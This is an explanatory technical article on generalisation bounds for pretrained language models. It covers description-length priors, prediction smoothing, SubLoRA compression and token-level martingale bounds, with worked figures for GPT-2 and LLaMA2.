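# Generalisation bounds for pretrained language models and the Hessian spectrum

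## What does a generalisation bound say about a language model, and when does it say nothing?

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on a trained model's loss on data outside its training set. It combines the training loss with a measure of the model's complexity. Such bounds are decades old, but for neural networks they were long too high to be useful, and the first informative ones for pretrained large language models appeared only in 2024. Later work has tied a language model's complexity to the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the model's loss. Roughly, if small changes to most of the weights barely affect the loss, the model can be stored in a small file, which gives a tighter bound.

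### The loss and the gap

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model whose architecture many of these experiments use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary at each position in a text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of that token's probability, called the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

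Loss is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. A token to which the model gave probability one half has a loss of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, and a token with probability one in a thousand has a loss of about 10 bits. The average loss over a text's tokens, in bits, is called bits per dimension (BPD), which in practice means bits per token. It is also a code length, because a compressor that uses the model's probabilities can store the text in about that many bits per token.

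In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) trained the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and measured a loss of 4.35 bits (3.01 nats) per token on validation text. This corresponds to a typical probability of about one in twenty for the correct next token.

The training loss R̂(h) of a model h is its average loss over the training data. The expected loss R(h) is its average loss over new text from the same source, and the generalisation gap is R(h) − R̂(h). A model that had memorised its training documents would have a training loss near zero and a large gap. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) split the expected loss into three parts: the randomness in text that no model could predict, the amount by which the training loss exceeds that randomness, and the gap.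 They note that the gap is extremely small compared with the other two parts when training passes over the data only a few times.

Anyone with held-out text can estimate the generalisation gap. A bound also relates the gap to some property of the model. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) concede that a plain statistical test of a frozen model on fresh data gives a tighter number than their own bound, but they object that such a test doesn't explain why the number is low.

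### Deriving the bound

Suppose the training set consists of m documents drawn independently from the same source, and the loss on any document lies in an interval of width Δ. The NLL has no maximum, so Lotfi and colleagues capped it by mixing a uniform distribution into the model's predictions, which is called prediction smoothing.

Consider first a single model h that someone fixed before seeing the data. Its losses on the m documents are independent, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that the training loss is misleadingly low by t or more:

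Pr[ R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t ] ≤ exp(−2mt²/Δ²)

This inequality does not apply directly to a trained model. Training selected the model because it did well on these documents, so its losses on them are no longer independent samples of its performance. We can get around this by making the inequality hold simultaneously for every model that training could have produced. There are finitely many of these, since a computer stores each weight with finite precision.

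Give each possible model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and fix these weights before looking at the data. P is called the prior. Now share out a small total failure probability δ, say 1%, so that model h gets the share P(h)·δ. Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality equal to that share and solving for t gives each model its own margin:

t(h) = Δ·√( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / (2m) )

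The chance that at least one model breaks its margin is no greater than the sum of the individual chances (the union bound), and that sum is at most δ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every model satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ·√( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / (2m) )

and the model that training happened to pick is among them. This is the finite-hypothesis bound. The version with a prior goes back to Langford and Seeger (2001), according to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), and the proof is short enough that Shalev-Shwartz, in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, fits it on one lecture slide.

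The prior need not represent anyone's belief about which model is right, and the training algorithm need not use it. Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but still valid. PAC-Bayes bounds, a related family, replace the single model with a probability distribution over models, and log 1/P(h) with the divergence of that distribution from the prior.

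### Description length as a prior

There are too many possible models to weight by hand, but codes provide a convenient rule for weighting them. Suppose that every model has a description in zeros and ones, and that no description is the beginning of another. Such a code is called prefix-free, and a reader can tell where each description ends without any marker. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−length) over all descriptions in a prefix-free code is at most 1.

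The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, proves this using a fair coin that is tossed repeatedly, with each result recorded as 0 or 1, until the sequence matches one of the descriptions. The chance of stopping at a given description of k bits is exactly 2^(−k), since the prefix-free property rules out an earlier stop. Stopping at one description excludes stopping at any other, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

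P(h) = 2^(−length) is therefore a legitimate prior. Write L(h) for the description length in nats (the number of bits times log 2). Then log 1/P(h) equals L(h), and the bound becomes

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ·√( (L(h) + log 1/δ) / (2m) )

If two models have the same training loss, the one with the shorter description has a smaller upper bound on its expected loss. The margin between the bound and the training loss grows with the square root of the description length, so a description one quarter as long halves the margin.

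Wilson's recipe for applying the bound is to train a model with any optimiser, measure its training loss and the size of its stored file, and put both numbers into the formula. An ordinary file is not a prefix-free code, but converting it adds only about twice the logarithm of the file size, or some 30 nats for a file of ten million bits. The ideal quantity would be the model's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No algorithm can compute that in general, but the size of any file from which the model can be rebuilt gives an upper limit on it.

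*Understanding Machine Learning* explains that the code must be fixed independently of the training data. Otherwise, we could assign GPT-2 a three-bit string after training, count it as extremely simple, and claim an excellent bound. Fixing the code in advance is a weak form of committing to a model in advance, with the commitment spread over many models instead of one. Assigning the string after training involves no such commitment, so the bound would not be valid.

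Smaller choices made after the fact also loosen the bound, but only slightly. When Lotfi and colleagues pick the best of several settings known beforehand, they add the bits needed to record the choice, which is three bits for eight settings.

### What counting parameters gives

The most obvious way to describe a network is to list its weights. GPT-2 small has 124 million of them, so at 16 bits each the list takes about 2 billion bits, or 1.38 billion nats. Lotfi and colleagues trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019) lists 8,013,769 documents. Δ is 15.6 bits, the range of the loss when the model's predictions are mixed half and half with uniform guessing.

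The ratio inside the square root is then 1.38 billion over 16 million, or about 86. Its square root is 9.3, which gives a margin of about 145 bits per token, while the model's actual loss is 4.35 bits. The confidence term, log 1/δ, adds almost nothing, since it is 4.6 nats for δ = 1%. If the model had been fixed before anyone saw the documents, that would be the only term, and the margin would be less than a hundredth of a bit. Nearly all of the 145 bits comes from letting the training data choose among 2^(2 billion) possible models.

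More data of the same kind would help only slowly. With 50 million documents the margin would still be 58 bits.

Language models trained in the usual way have more training tokens than parameters, but fewer training documents than parameters. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore misdescribe the puzzle of these models when they say that parameters vastly outnumber training tokens. For example, *owt-gpt2bpe-9B*, a copy of OpenWebText published by the Hugging Face user stanpony, has about 9 billion training tokens, or more than 70 for each parameter of GPT-2 small. By the estimate that Finzi and colleagues use, models that split computing power most efficiently between parameters and data have roughly 20 tokens per parameter. But the tokens within a document depend on one another, so the basic form of the bound cannot count them as separate data points and uses the number of documents instead.

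Older measures of complexity, such as the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, do no better on large networks, because they depend on what a whole class of models can fit, and large networks can fit even random noise. The description-length bound counts only the complexity of the model that training found, so a larger network can in principle have a better bound than a smaller one if its trained weights compress to a smaller file.

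### When a bound is vacuous

Researchers judge whether a bound is informative by comparing it with the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, 1/V. That model's loss is log V on any text, which is 15.62 bits (10.8 nats) per token for V = 50,257. A bound at or above log V, such as a proved bound of 145 bits per token, is vacuous because a model that guesses at random would also satisfy it.

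The threshold rises with vocabulary size. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, who apply the same test, put it at 15.62 bits for GPT-2 and 17.97 bits for Google's Gemma-2B, which has a larger vocabulary. The same bound in bits per token can therefore be vacuous for GPT-2 but informative for Gemma-2B.

A loss below log V is easy to achieve because some tokens are far more common than others. A model that knew only these frequencies, and not even the previous word, would already be well below that. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, estimated how far an English web corpus of about 10 billion tokens could be compressed using token frequencies alone. With a vocabulary of 49,000, the estimate was 10.43 billion bytes, or a little over 8 bits per token. A bound of 10 bits per token would therefore be non-vacuous but would not show whether the model uses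 context at all.

Real models pass the threshold almost as soon as training begins. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports the loss of Pythia-160M, an open model from the research group EleutherAI whose vocabulary is about the same size as GPT-2's. The loss was 11.04 nats after two training steps, 10.47 after sixteen, 8.19 after 128 and 4.71 after 2,000.

Even so, a non-vacuous bound is hard to prove. Suppose that GPT-2 small keeps a training loss of about 4.35 bits and that smoothing adds up to 1 bit. That leaves roughly 10 bits for the margin, so with 8 million documents the model's description can be no longer than about 10 million bits. This is less than a tenth of a bit per parameter, a 200-fold reduction from the 16-bit file. Finzi and colleagues likewise say that document-level bounds require more than hundredfold compression, which they describe as severe enough to cripple the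 model.

### Rounding the weights, and curvature

The simplest way to shorten the description is quantisation, which means rounding each weight to one of a small set of allowed values. With b bits per weight there are 2^b allowed values, and the description of N weights takes about bN bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the description to a quarter of its length and halves the margin, which for GPT-2 small falls from 145 bits to 72. Lotfi and colleagues did this kind of calculation on the full model, rounding its weights and then compressing them with a code that gives common values shorter strings. Their bound was 70.76 bits, more than four times the guessing threshold.

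Rounding also changes the model's predictions and usually raises the training loss. This increase, called the quantisation gap, limits how far one can reduce b. Its size depends on how sensitive the loss is to small errors in the weights.

Take a model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, at a point where training has brought the loss to a minimum. Let e₁ and e₂ be the rounding errors, and suppose that the loss near the minimum rises by

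½·(100·e₁² + 0.04·e₂²) nats

An error of 0.1 in w₁ raises the loss by 0.5 nats, while the same error in w₂ raises it by 0.0002 nats. The loss surface is a long valley, steep in the w₁ direction and almost flat in the w₂ direction.

Suppose that both weights lie between −1 and 1, and that rounding each one may raise the loss by at most 0.005 nats. The error in w₁ can then be at most 0.01, which requires 100 evenly spaced values, or 7 bits. The error in w₂ can be as large as 0.5, so two values, −0.5 and 0.5, are enough, and w₂ needs only 1 bit. The curvature along w₁ is 2,500 times greater than along w₂, but the tolerable error is only 50 times smaller, because the increase in loss grows with the square of the error.

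The numbers 100 and 0.04 come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For the two weights here, it is a 2 × 2 table with 100 and 0.04 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Usually the off-diagonal entries are not zero, because changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. The flat direction may then be a combination, such as raising w₁ while lowering w₂ by the same amount. The eigenvectors of the Hessian are directions that do not interact in this way, like w₁ and w₂ in the example, and the eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The full set of eigenvalues is the Hessian spectrum. For GPT-2 small the table would have 124 million rows, and the number of bits that its curvature allows depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall.

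## How did the first bounds that beat random guessing work?

Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models by training GPT-2 small so that a short list of numbers determined all 124 million of its weights, then storing only that list. They did not use the Hessian spectrum or work out how coarsely they could round each weight of a finished model.

The method came from image classification. Dziugaite and Roy had proved the first non-vacuous bound for a neural network, an error rate of at most 16.1% on a simplified handwritten-digit task. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues then proved bounds on harder datasets by compressing the networks, in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they proved an error rate of at most 58.2%, compared with 90% for random guessing.

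This method was hard to apply to language models because tokens depend on one another, the NLL has no maximum, and a language model has far too many parameters to store them all.

### Whole documents as data points

Neighbouring tokens depend on each other, so Lotfi and colleagues treated each document as one data point, whose loss is its average number of bits per token. This still assumes that documents are independent, which is reasonable for pages that different people wrote. OpenWebText's creators also removed near-duplicates, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which eliminated the most obvious violations of that assumption.

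This kind of bound covers new documents from the same source, which is what most people mean by generalisation. But the sample is small, so for the same model description the margin is about 33 times wider than it would be if OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens were independent data points.

### Capping the loss

Prediction smoothing puts a maximum on the loss by replacing the model's probability p for each token with

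(1 − α)·p + α/V

where V is the vocabulary size and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of uniform guessing in the mixture. The worst case is now p = 0, where the loss is log₂(V/α). The best case is p = 1, where the loss is −log₂(1 − α + α/V). The difference between the two is the width of the interval in which every loss must fall:

Δ = log₂(V/α) + log₂(1 − α + α/V) = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α)

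A document's loss is an average of token losses, so it falls in the same interval.

Smoothing also lowers the probability of good predictions. The smoothed probability is at least (1 − α)·p, so the loss on any token rises by at most log₂(1/(1 − α)) bits. For GPT-2's vocabulary, the two effects compare as follows.

| α | Δ (bits) | Largest possible rise in loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.2 | 0.01 |
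| 0.1 | 18.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 12.4 | 3.3 |

The margin is Δ times a factor that depends on the description length, √((L(h) + log 1/δ)/(2m)). Suppose this factor is 0.1. With α = 0.1, the margin is 1.88 bits and smoothing raises the loss by at most 0.15 bits, for a total of at most about 2.0 bits. With α = 0.5, the total can reach 2.6 bits. A longer description makes Δ matter more and so favours heavier smoothing. Lotfi and colleagues tried a grid of values for α and kept the best.

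Smoothing cannot make the bound beat random guessing if the model's description is too long. When the factor is 1 or more, the bound is at least the bottom of the interval plus its full width, which is the top of the interval. The loss of uniform guessing, log₂ V, always falls inside the interval, so the bound cannot be below log₂ V, whatever α is and however well the model fits. With 8 million documents, the factor reaches 1 when the description is about 23 million bits long, which is less than a fifth of a bit for each parameter of GPT-2 small.

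### Describing 124 million weights with a short list

To get far below that limit, Lotfi and colleagues combined two ways of training fewer numbers.

One technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which engineers mostly use to fine-tune pretrained models. It fixes a weight matrix at its starting value W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that W = W₀ + AB and training changes only A and B. A typical square matrix in GPT-2 small has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 entries. If A and B have rank 4, A has four columns and B has four rows, and together they have 6,144 entries.

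The other is subspace training, which uses a random matrix P, fixed before training, and sets the weights to θ = θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is the random starting point and w is a list of d numbers. Training adjusts only w, so the weights can move only along d random directions. Li and colleagues had used this to measure how hard a task is, by searching for the smallest d at which a network could still fit its training data. Lotfi and colleagues turned it into a compression method in their 2022 work on images.

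The combination, which they named SubLoRA, is

θ = θ₀ + LoRA(Pw)

The product Pw supplies the entries of all the thin matrices A and B. The function LoRA then multiplies each pair and puts the results in the right places among the weights. In GPT-2, Lotfi and colleagues applied this to the attention layers, which let the model combine information from different positions in the text, and to the final layer, which produces the predictions. The other weights stayed at their random starting values.

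A random number generator produces both θ₀ and P, so anyone with its seed can rebuild them exactly. They therefore add almost nothing to the description, even though θ₀ has 124 million entries. With a million entries in the thin matrices and d = 20,000, P would have 20 billion entries, which would be awkward to hold in memory. Lotfi and colleagues instead built P as the Kronecker product of two small random matrices, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. Here, each small matrix would have about 140,000 entries.

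Only w carries information from the training data, so only w needs rounding and storing. The 2022 paper describes how to do this economically. Each entry of w takes one of a few allowed values, and training adjusts these values together with w. An arithmetic coder then gives common values shorter codes than rare ones. If a fraction p_k of the entries takes the k-th value, the average cost per entry is close to the entropy H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k. With K allowed values, the whole description takes at most

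⌈d·H⌉ + K·(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2 bits

where the middle term pays for listing the allowed values at 16 bits each and for recording how often each one occurs.

For example, with d = 20,000, eight allowed values and an entropy of 2.5 bits per entry, the entries of w take 50,000 bits and everything else takes 250, for a total of about 6 kilobytes. With 8 million documents and α = 0.5, the margin is only 0.73 bits per token. A larger d lets the model fit better but lengthens the description, so Lotfi and colleagues trained models with different values of d and looked for the best bound.

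### Estimating the training loss from a sample

The bound contains the training loss over all 8 million documents, and computing that loss requires running the model on every document. Lotfi and colleagues instead computed the loss on about 10,000 documents chosen at random.

This needs a second inequality, but a cheap one. Once training has finished, the model is fixed and so is its loss on every training document. A random choice of n documents made at that point is independent of the model, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, with no prior and no description length. If R̂ₙ(h) is the average loss on the sample, the two inequalities together give

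R(h) ≤ R̂ₙ(h) + Δ·√( (L(h) + log 1/δ₁) / (2m) ) + Δ·√( log(1/δ₂) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. For n = 10,000, Δ = 15.6 bits and δ₂ = 0.5%, the last term is a quarter of a bit. In exchange, the calculation ran 900 times faster.

The bound still divides the description length by the full number of documents, m. If the 10,000 sampled documents were the only data points, the 6-kilobyte description above would give a margin of about 20 bits, and the bound would be vacuous.

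### The bounds for GPT-2 small

Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on OpenWebText in several ways and computed the bound for each.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Bound (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 |
| Random subspace alone | 14.59 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 |

The SubLoRA bound beat random guessing by 3.5 bits. Subspace training alone also gave a bound better than random guessing, but a weaker one, probably because training in a random subspace of the full weights is too restricted to fit the text well.

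The SubLoRA model's loss on validation text was 10.53 bits, 1.6 bits below the bound. If its training loss was about the same, that gap corresponds to a model description of roughly 30 kilobytes, compared with about 250 megabytes for the ordinary model at 16 bits per weight.

The bound of 12.12 is almost 8 bits above the ordinary model's validation loss of 4.35. More than 6 of those bits arise because SubLoRA made the model worse, so a tighter inequality would have helped only a little unless it also allowed a longer description of the model.

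### Do larger models get better bounds?

Lotfi and colleagues repeated the calculation for models of up to 849 million parameters and concluded that larger models have better bounds and are more compressible. SubLoRA's description length depends on w and does not include the model's parameter count. A larger model can therefore use the same 30 kilobytes, and its bound improves if it reaches a lower loss with them.

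The evidence that the bounds improve with model size is weak. The bound fell from 12.12 bits at 124 million parameters to 11.95 at 849 million, a drop of only 0.17 bits for a nearly sevenfold increase in size, and it did not fall steadily in between. For top-k error, which counts how often the correct token is missing from the model's k most probable guesses, the smaller models had better bounds.

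Lotfi and colleagues also searched fewer training settings for the larger models, so a full search might have widened those models' lead. But the differences are so small that the choice of settings could matter as much as the size of the model. The results show that extra parameters need not make a bound worse, but not that they make it better. When the same group later rounded the weights of ordinary pretrained GPT-2 models, without SubLoRA, the larger models had worse bounds.

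### What the certified model learned

Token frequencies alone are enough to beat random guessing, so Lotfi and colleagues tested whether word order mattered by shuffling the tokens within each training sequence and training again. Shuffling keeps the token frequencies, and even the topic of each text, but destroys grammar and phrases. The bounds for shuffled sequences were worse than those for ordinary ones, so the model had learned something about order that it could store in very few bits. In a similar experiment in the 2022 paper, shuffling the pixels of images also made the networks less compressible and the bounds worse.

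By a later measure, though, the SubLoRA model, the first language model with a non-vacuous bound, hadn't learned much. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) applied a sharper bound, which counts tokens instead of documents, to this model and to simple tables of statistics from the same corpus. The bound was 10.49 bits for the SubLoRA model, 10.5 for a table of which token tends to follow which, and 11.3 for a table of token frequencies.

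The SubLoRA model had a validation loss of 10.53 bits, which means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 1,500, compared with about 1 in 20 for the ordinary GPT-2 small. Its text was correspondingly bad, and the samples that Lotfi and colleagues printed in an appendix are ungrammatical.

It is hard to build a language model from random weights with so few numbers, but compression to a few kilobytes does far less harm when the starting model is already good. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, started with Qwen3.5-4B, an already trained language model, and trained it further by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards correct answers. Their method, which descends from SubLoRA, stores only the change to the model. Using about 500,000 prompts as data points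 in most domains, they proved lower bounds on accuracy that were within 6 to 11% of the accuracy on the training prompts and above the original model's accuracy.

That result covers only the further training and treats everything Qwen3.5-4B learned in pretraining as given. A bound on pretraining can't start from a trained model, so it must account for everything the model learns about language. Counting each document as one data point gave too few data points for that. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues note that the document-level bound was vacuous for every version of GPT-2 with enough trainable parameters to write good text.

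## How can tokens that depend on each other count as data points?

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent data points, and the average of dependent ones can stay far from its expected value however many there are. Valiant and Wootters (2026), in *Martingales, the Doob Martingale, and Azuma-Hoeffding Tail Bounds*, give an extreme case in which a single coin toss decides whether n quantities are all 0 or all 1. Their average is then either 0 or 1, never near its expected value of one half. Similarly, a corpus that repeated one random sentence a billion times would contain only one independent data point, despite its billions of tokens.

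Even so, in their second 2024 paper, Lotfi and colleagues proved a bound that divides the description length by the number of tokens. They did this by bounding a slightly different quantity. At each position in the training text, they compared the model's loss on the actual next token with its expected loss given the preceding text. These differences depend on one another, but they form a martingale difference sequence, so an inequality as strong as Hoeffding's applies to them.

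### A fair game with dependent rounds

A gambler bets $1 on a fair coin toss, then bets $1 on a second toss after a win or $2 after a loss. The rounds depend on each other because the first toss determines the size of the second bet. The four equally likely totals after two rounds are +2, 0, +1 and −3 dollars, which average zero. The expected gain in the second round is also zero, whether the first round was a win or a loss.

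In a martingale difference sequence, each quantity has an expected value of zero given everything that came before. The running total is a martingale, and a gambler's net winnings from fair bets are an example. If each bet wins or loses at most B, the chance of being at least λ ahead after t rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2tB²)). Valiant and Wootters stress that this holds for any betting strategy. With a $1 limit and 10,000 rounds, the chance of being at least $300 ahead is at most about 1.1%.

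The general result is Azuma's inequality. In the version that Roch, in *Azuma's inequality*, proves, each difference Z_i has mean zero given the past and lies in an interval of width at most c_i, whose ends may depend on the past. Then

Pr[ Z₁ + … + Z_m ≥ β ] ≤ exp( −2β² / (c₁² + … + c_m²) )

If every width is Δ and β = mt, the right-hand side is exp(−2mt²/Δ²), exactly as in Hoeffding's inequality.

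The proof starts by bounding the probability, for any s > 0, by the expected value of exp(s(Z₁ + … + Z_m)) divided by exp(sβ). If the differences were independent, this expected value would split into a product of m factors. Since they may not be, we fix the first m − 1 differences, so that only the last is random. It still has mean zero and lies in an interval of width at most c_m, so by Hoeffding's lemma the expected value of exp(sZ_m) is at most exp(s²c_m²/8), whatever the earlier values were. We replace exp(sZ_m) with this bound, then do the same for Z_{m−1}, and so on down to Z₁. The probability is therefore at most exp(s²(c₁² + … + c_m²)/8 − sβ), and choosing the s that minimises this bound gives the inequality.

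### From bets to next tokens

Suppose we fix a model before seeing the data. After some context, the data source continues with "tea" or "coffee", each with probability one half, and the model gives "tea" a probability of one half and "coffee" one quarter. The loss is 1 bit for "tea" and 2 bits for "coffee", so the expected loss is 1.5 bits. The expected loss minus the actual loss is +0.5 bits for "tea" and −0.5 bits for "coffee", so its mean is zero. The word that appears affects every later context in the document, but in each of those contexts the difference again has mean zero.

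Prediction smoothing, which mixes some uniform guessing into the model's predictions, keeps the loss at position i within an interval of width Δ_i, so Azuma's inequality applies. The rest of the derivation, with its union bound over all possible models, is the same as for documents. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

(1/m) Σ E[ −log₂ p_h(X_i | x_<i) | x_<i ] ≤ R̂(h) + Δ̂·√( (L(h) + log 1/δ) / (2m) )

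Here x_<i is the text before position i, X_i is a next token newly sampled from the data source, m is the number of training tokens, and Δ̂ is the root mean square of the widths Δ_i. The left-hand side is the token-wise risk.

Most of the mathematics already existed. *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues, 2011) extended PAC-Bayes bounds from independent data to martingales, and Lotfi and colleagues describe their contribution as making such bounds practical for language models.

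A small extra output layer predicted α, the share of uniform guessing, separately for each context, and most of the predicted values were between about 0.05 and 0.15. This tightened the bounds noticeably, but it leaves a small gap in the proof, because Azuma's inequality needs limits on the widths that are fixed in advance, and these widths depend on which contexts the data source produces. Running the argument for a grid of values of s would fix this. It would add only the logarithm of the number of grid points to the description length, which is negligible next to billions of tokens.

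Counting tokens as data points gives OpenWebText about 9 billion of them, enough for a non-vacuous bound even on an uncompressed model. GPT-2 small at 16 bits per weight takes 1.38 billion nats to encode, so the square root of 1.38 billion over 18 billion is 0.28. With α = 0.1 the margin is 5.2 bits, compared with 145 bits when documents were the data points. Adding the model's loss of about 4.5 bits after smoothing gives a bound of roughly 9.7 bits, below the 15.62 bits of random guessing.

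### Old contexts, new tokens

The token-wise risk is the average loss when each next token is redrawn but the text before it stays as it was in training. It isn't the loss on new documents, which contain contexts the model has never seen.

A small token-wise gap rules out widespread memorisation of tokens that their contexts leave uncertain. Suppose that a context has eight equally likely next tokens. No model can have an expected loss below 3 bits there, so a model that had memorised the actual token, with a training loss near zero, would have a gap of about 3 bits or more. But if the context determines the next token, redrawing it gives the same token, so memorising it doesn't widen the gap.

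The theorem also permits a model that works only on its training documents. One example is GPT-2 small at 4 bits per weight, plus a compact table that recognises the first 20 tokens of every training document. After the twentieth token, the model uses GPT-2's predictions if the table recognises the opening and guesses uniformly otherwise. If the table may wrongly accept 1% of new openings, it needs about 10 bits per document, or 80 million bits for OpenWebText. With α = 0.1, the margin rises from 2.6 to 2.8 bits and the token-wise risk doesn't change, yet the model is useless on nearly every new document. Nobody expects ordinary training to produce such a model, but the example shows that the theorem alone can't justify the step from old contexts to new documents. Finzi and colleagues, who later bounded the same quantity with a tighter inequality, agree that its relation to generalisation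 on full sequences is not fully understood.

In some applications, the fixed contexts are the ones of interest. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of antibody design, where biologists start from known sequences and change individual amino acids. They trained models with 94, 212 and 377 million parameters on families of human antibody sequences and obtained bounds of 1.62, 2.06 and 2.41 bits, compared with 4.86 bits for random guessing.

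For ordinary text, their first defence is that next tokens are hard to predict even from a known context. They used LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, as a stand-in for the source of the text, and measured the entropy of its next-token distribution in contexts from a large training corpus. The entropy was substantial for many tokens, especially near the beginning of a text, and was about as high at position 768 as at position 128. A model therefore couldn't predict redrawn tokens just by remembering which ones occurred. This answers the worry about memorised tokens well, but it doesn't deal with a model that recognises its training documents.

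Their second defence is that the token-wise risk tracks performance on other tasks. They estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, by having LLaMA2-7B sample 10,000 next tokens in fixed contexts. The estimates had a 97.9% correlation with the models' average accuracy on downstream tasks and a 99.1% correlation with their perplexity, a measure computed from the loss, where lower is better.

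Four data points cannot show much. Larger GPT-2 models are better at almost everything, so nearly any measure of quality that improves with size would correlate highly with accuracy. The estimate also measures how well GPT-2 predicts LLaMA2-7B's choices, which is a good but imperfect proxy for how well it predicts text. Most importantly, these correlations are for the left-hand side of the inequality, and the bound on the right-hand side can behave very differently.

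Lotfi and colleagues report similar correlations, of 98.9% and 99.4%, for the bounds themselves. Those came from three models compressed with SubLoRA, whose description length need not grow with the number of parameters. For ordinary GPT-2 models with rounded weights, the relationship reverses. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy rises from 46% to 60% between the small and large models, while the bound gets worse. The correlation between accuracy and the bound is still about 92%, but the more accurate models have worse bounds.

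### The bounds for GPT-2 and LLaMA2

With a thousand times more data points, the extreme compression of SubLoRA was no longer worthwhile, so Lotfi and colleagues tried less restrictive ways of building each weight matrix from fewer numbers. They used LoRA without the random subspace, Kronecker products of two smaller matrices, and Monarch matrices, which multiply two matrices that are zero outside small blocks, with a reordering in between. They also took the GPT-2 models that OpenAI had trained in the ordinary way and compressed them only by rounding the weights afterwards.

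| Model | Token-level bound (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, SubLoRA | 10.49 |
| GPT-2 small, Kronecker | 8.03 |
| GPT-2 small, LoRA | 7.85 |
| GPT-2 small, Monarch | 7.65 |
| GPT-2 small (124M), ordinary training, rounded | 7.61 |
| GPT-2 medium (355M), ordinary training, rounded | 8.50 |
| GPT-2 large (774M), ordinary training, rounded | 10.47 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 |

The model with the best bound needed no unusual training, and its sample text is fluent and grammatical, unlike SubLoRA's. But the bounds apply only to the rounded models. As *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out, a bound on a compressed model need not hold for the original.

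The same method works for much larger models if there are enough tokens. Lotfi and colleagues evaluated LLaMA2 on Amber, a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens that includes web pages, code, Wikipedia and scientific papers. They used public versions whose weights had already been rounded by QuIP#, a quantisation method. At 2 bits per weight, the main results give bounds of 4.28 bits per token for the 7-billion-parameter model, 4.51 for 13 billion and 6.39 for 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The 70-billion figure seems to be a mistake, because the full results in the appendix give that model a bound of 6.14. The version fine-tuned for chat has a bound of 6.40 there, and its error rates match those in the main results.

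| LLaMA2 model | 2 bits per weight | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
| 13B | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
| 70B | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |

The bounds worsen with model size and with precision, even though larger models fit the text better. We can see why by working out the margin for the 70-billion model by hand. At 2 bits per weight, its description takes 140 billion bits, or 97 billion nats. Dividing by twice the number of tokens, 2.4 trillion, gives 0.040, whose square root is 0.20. LLaMA2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so with α = 0.1 the width of the loss interval is

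Δ = log₂(1 + 0.9 × 32,000/0.1) ≈ 18.1 bits

and the margin is about 3.6 bits. This illustration doesn't use the exact smoothing or compressed file size, but it accounts for most of the distance between the bound and the model's loss, which is under 3 bits. The same calculation gives a margin of 1.2 bits for the 7-billion model and 1.6 bits for the 13-billion model.

With the data fixed, the margin grows with the square root of the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore has a margin about three times as large, but its loss improves by only a few tenths of a bit. So the bounds don't explain why larger models generalise as well as smaller ones trained on the same data.

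The problem comes from counting a fixed number of bits for every weight, whether or not the weight holds useful information. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) used a description of the model whose length doesn't depend directly on the parameter count, and its token-level bounds improved as models got larger on a fixed set of 2 billion tokens.

### Why not just use held-out text?

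Meta hasn't published LLaMA2's training data, so we don't know how much of Amber it includes. Lotfi and colleagues say that their bounds remain valid anyway, and they are right. The inequality holds for every possible set of rounded weights at once, so it doesn't matter how Meta trained the model or on what data.

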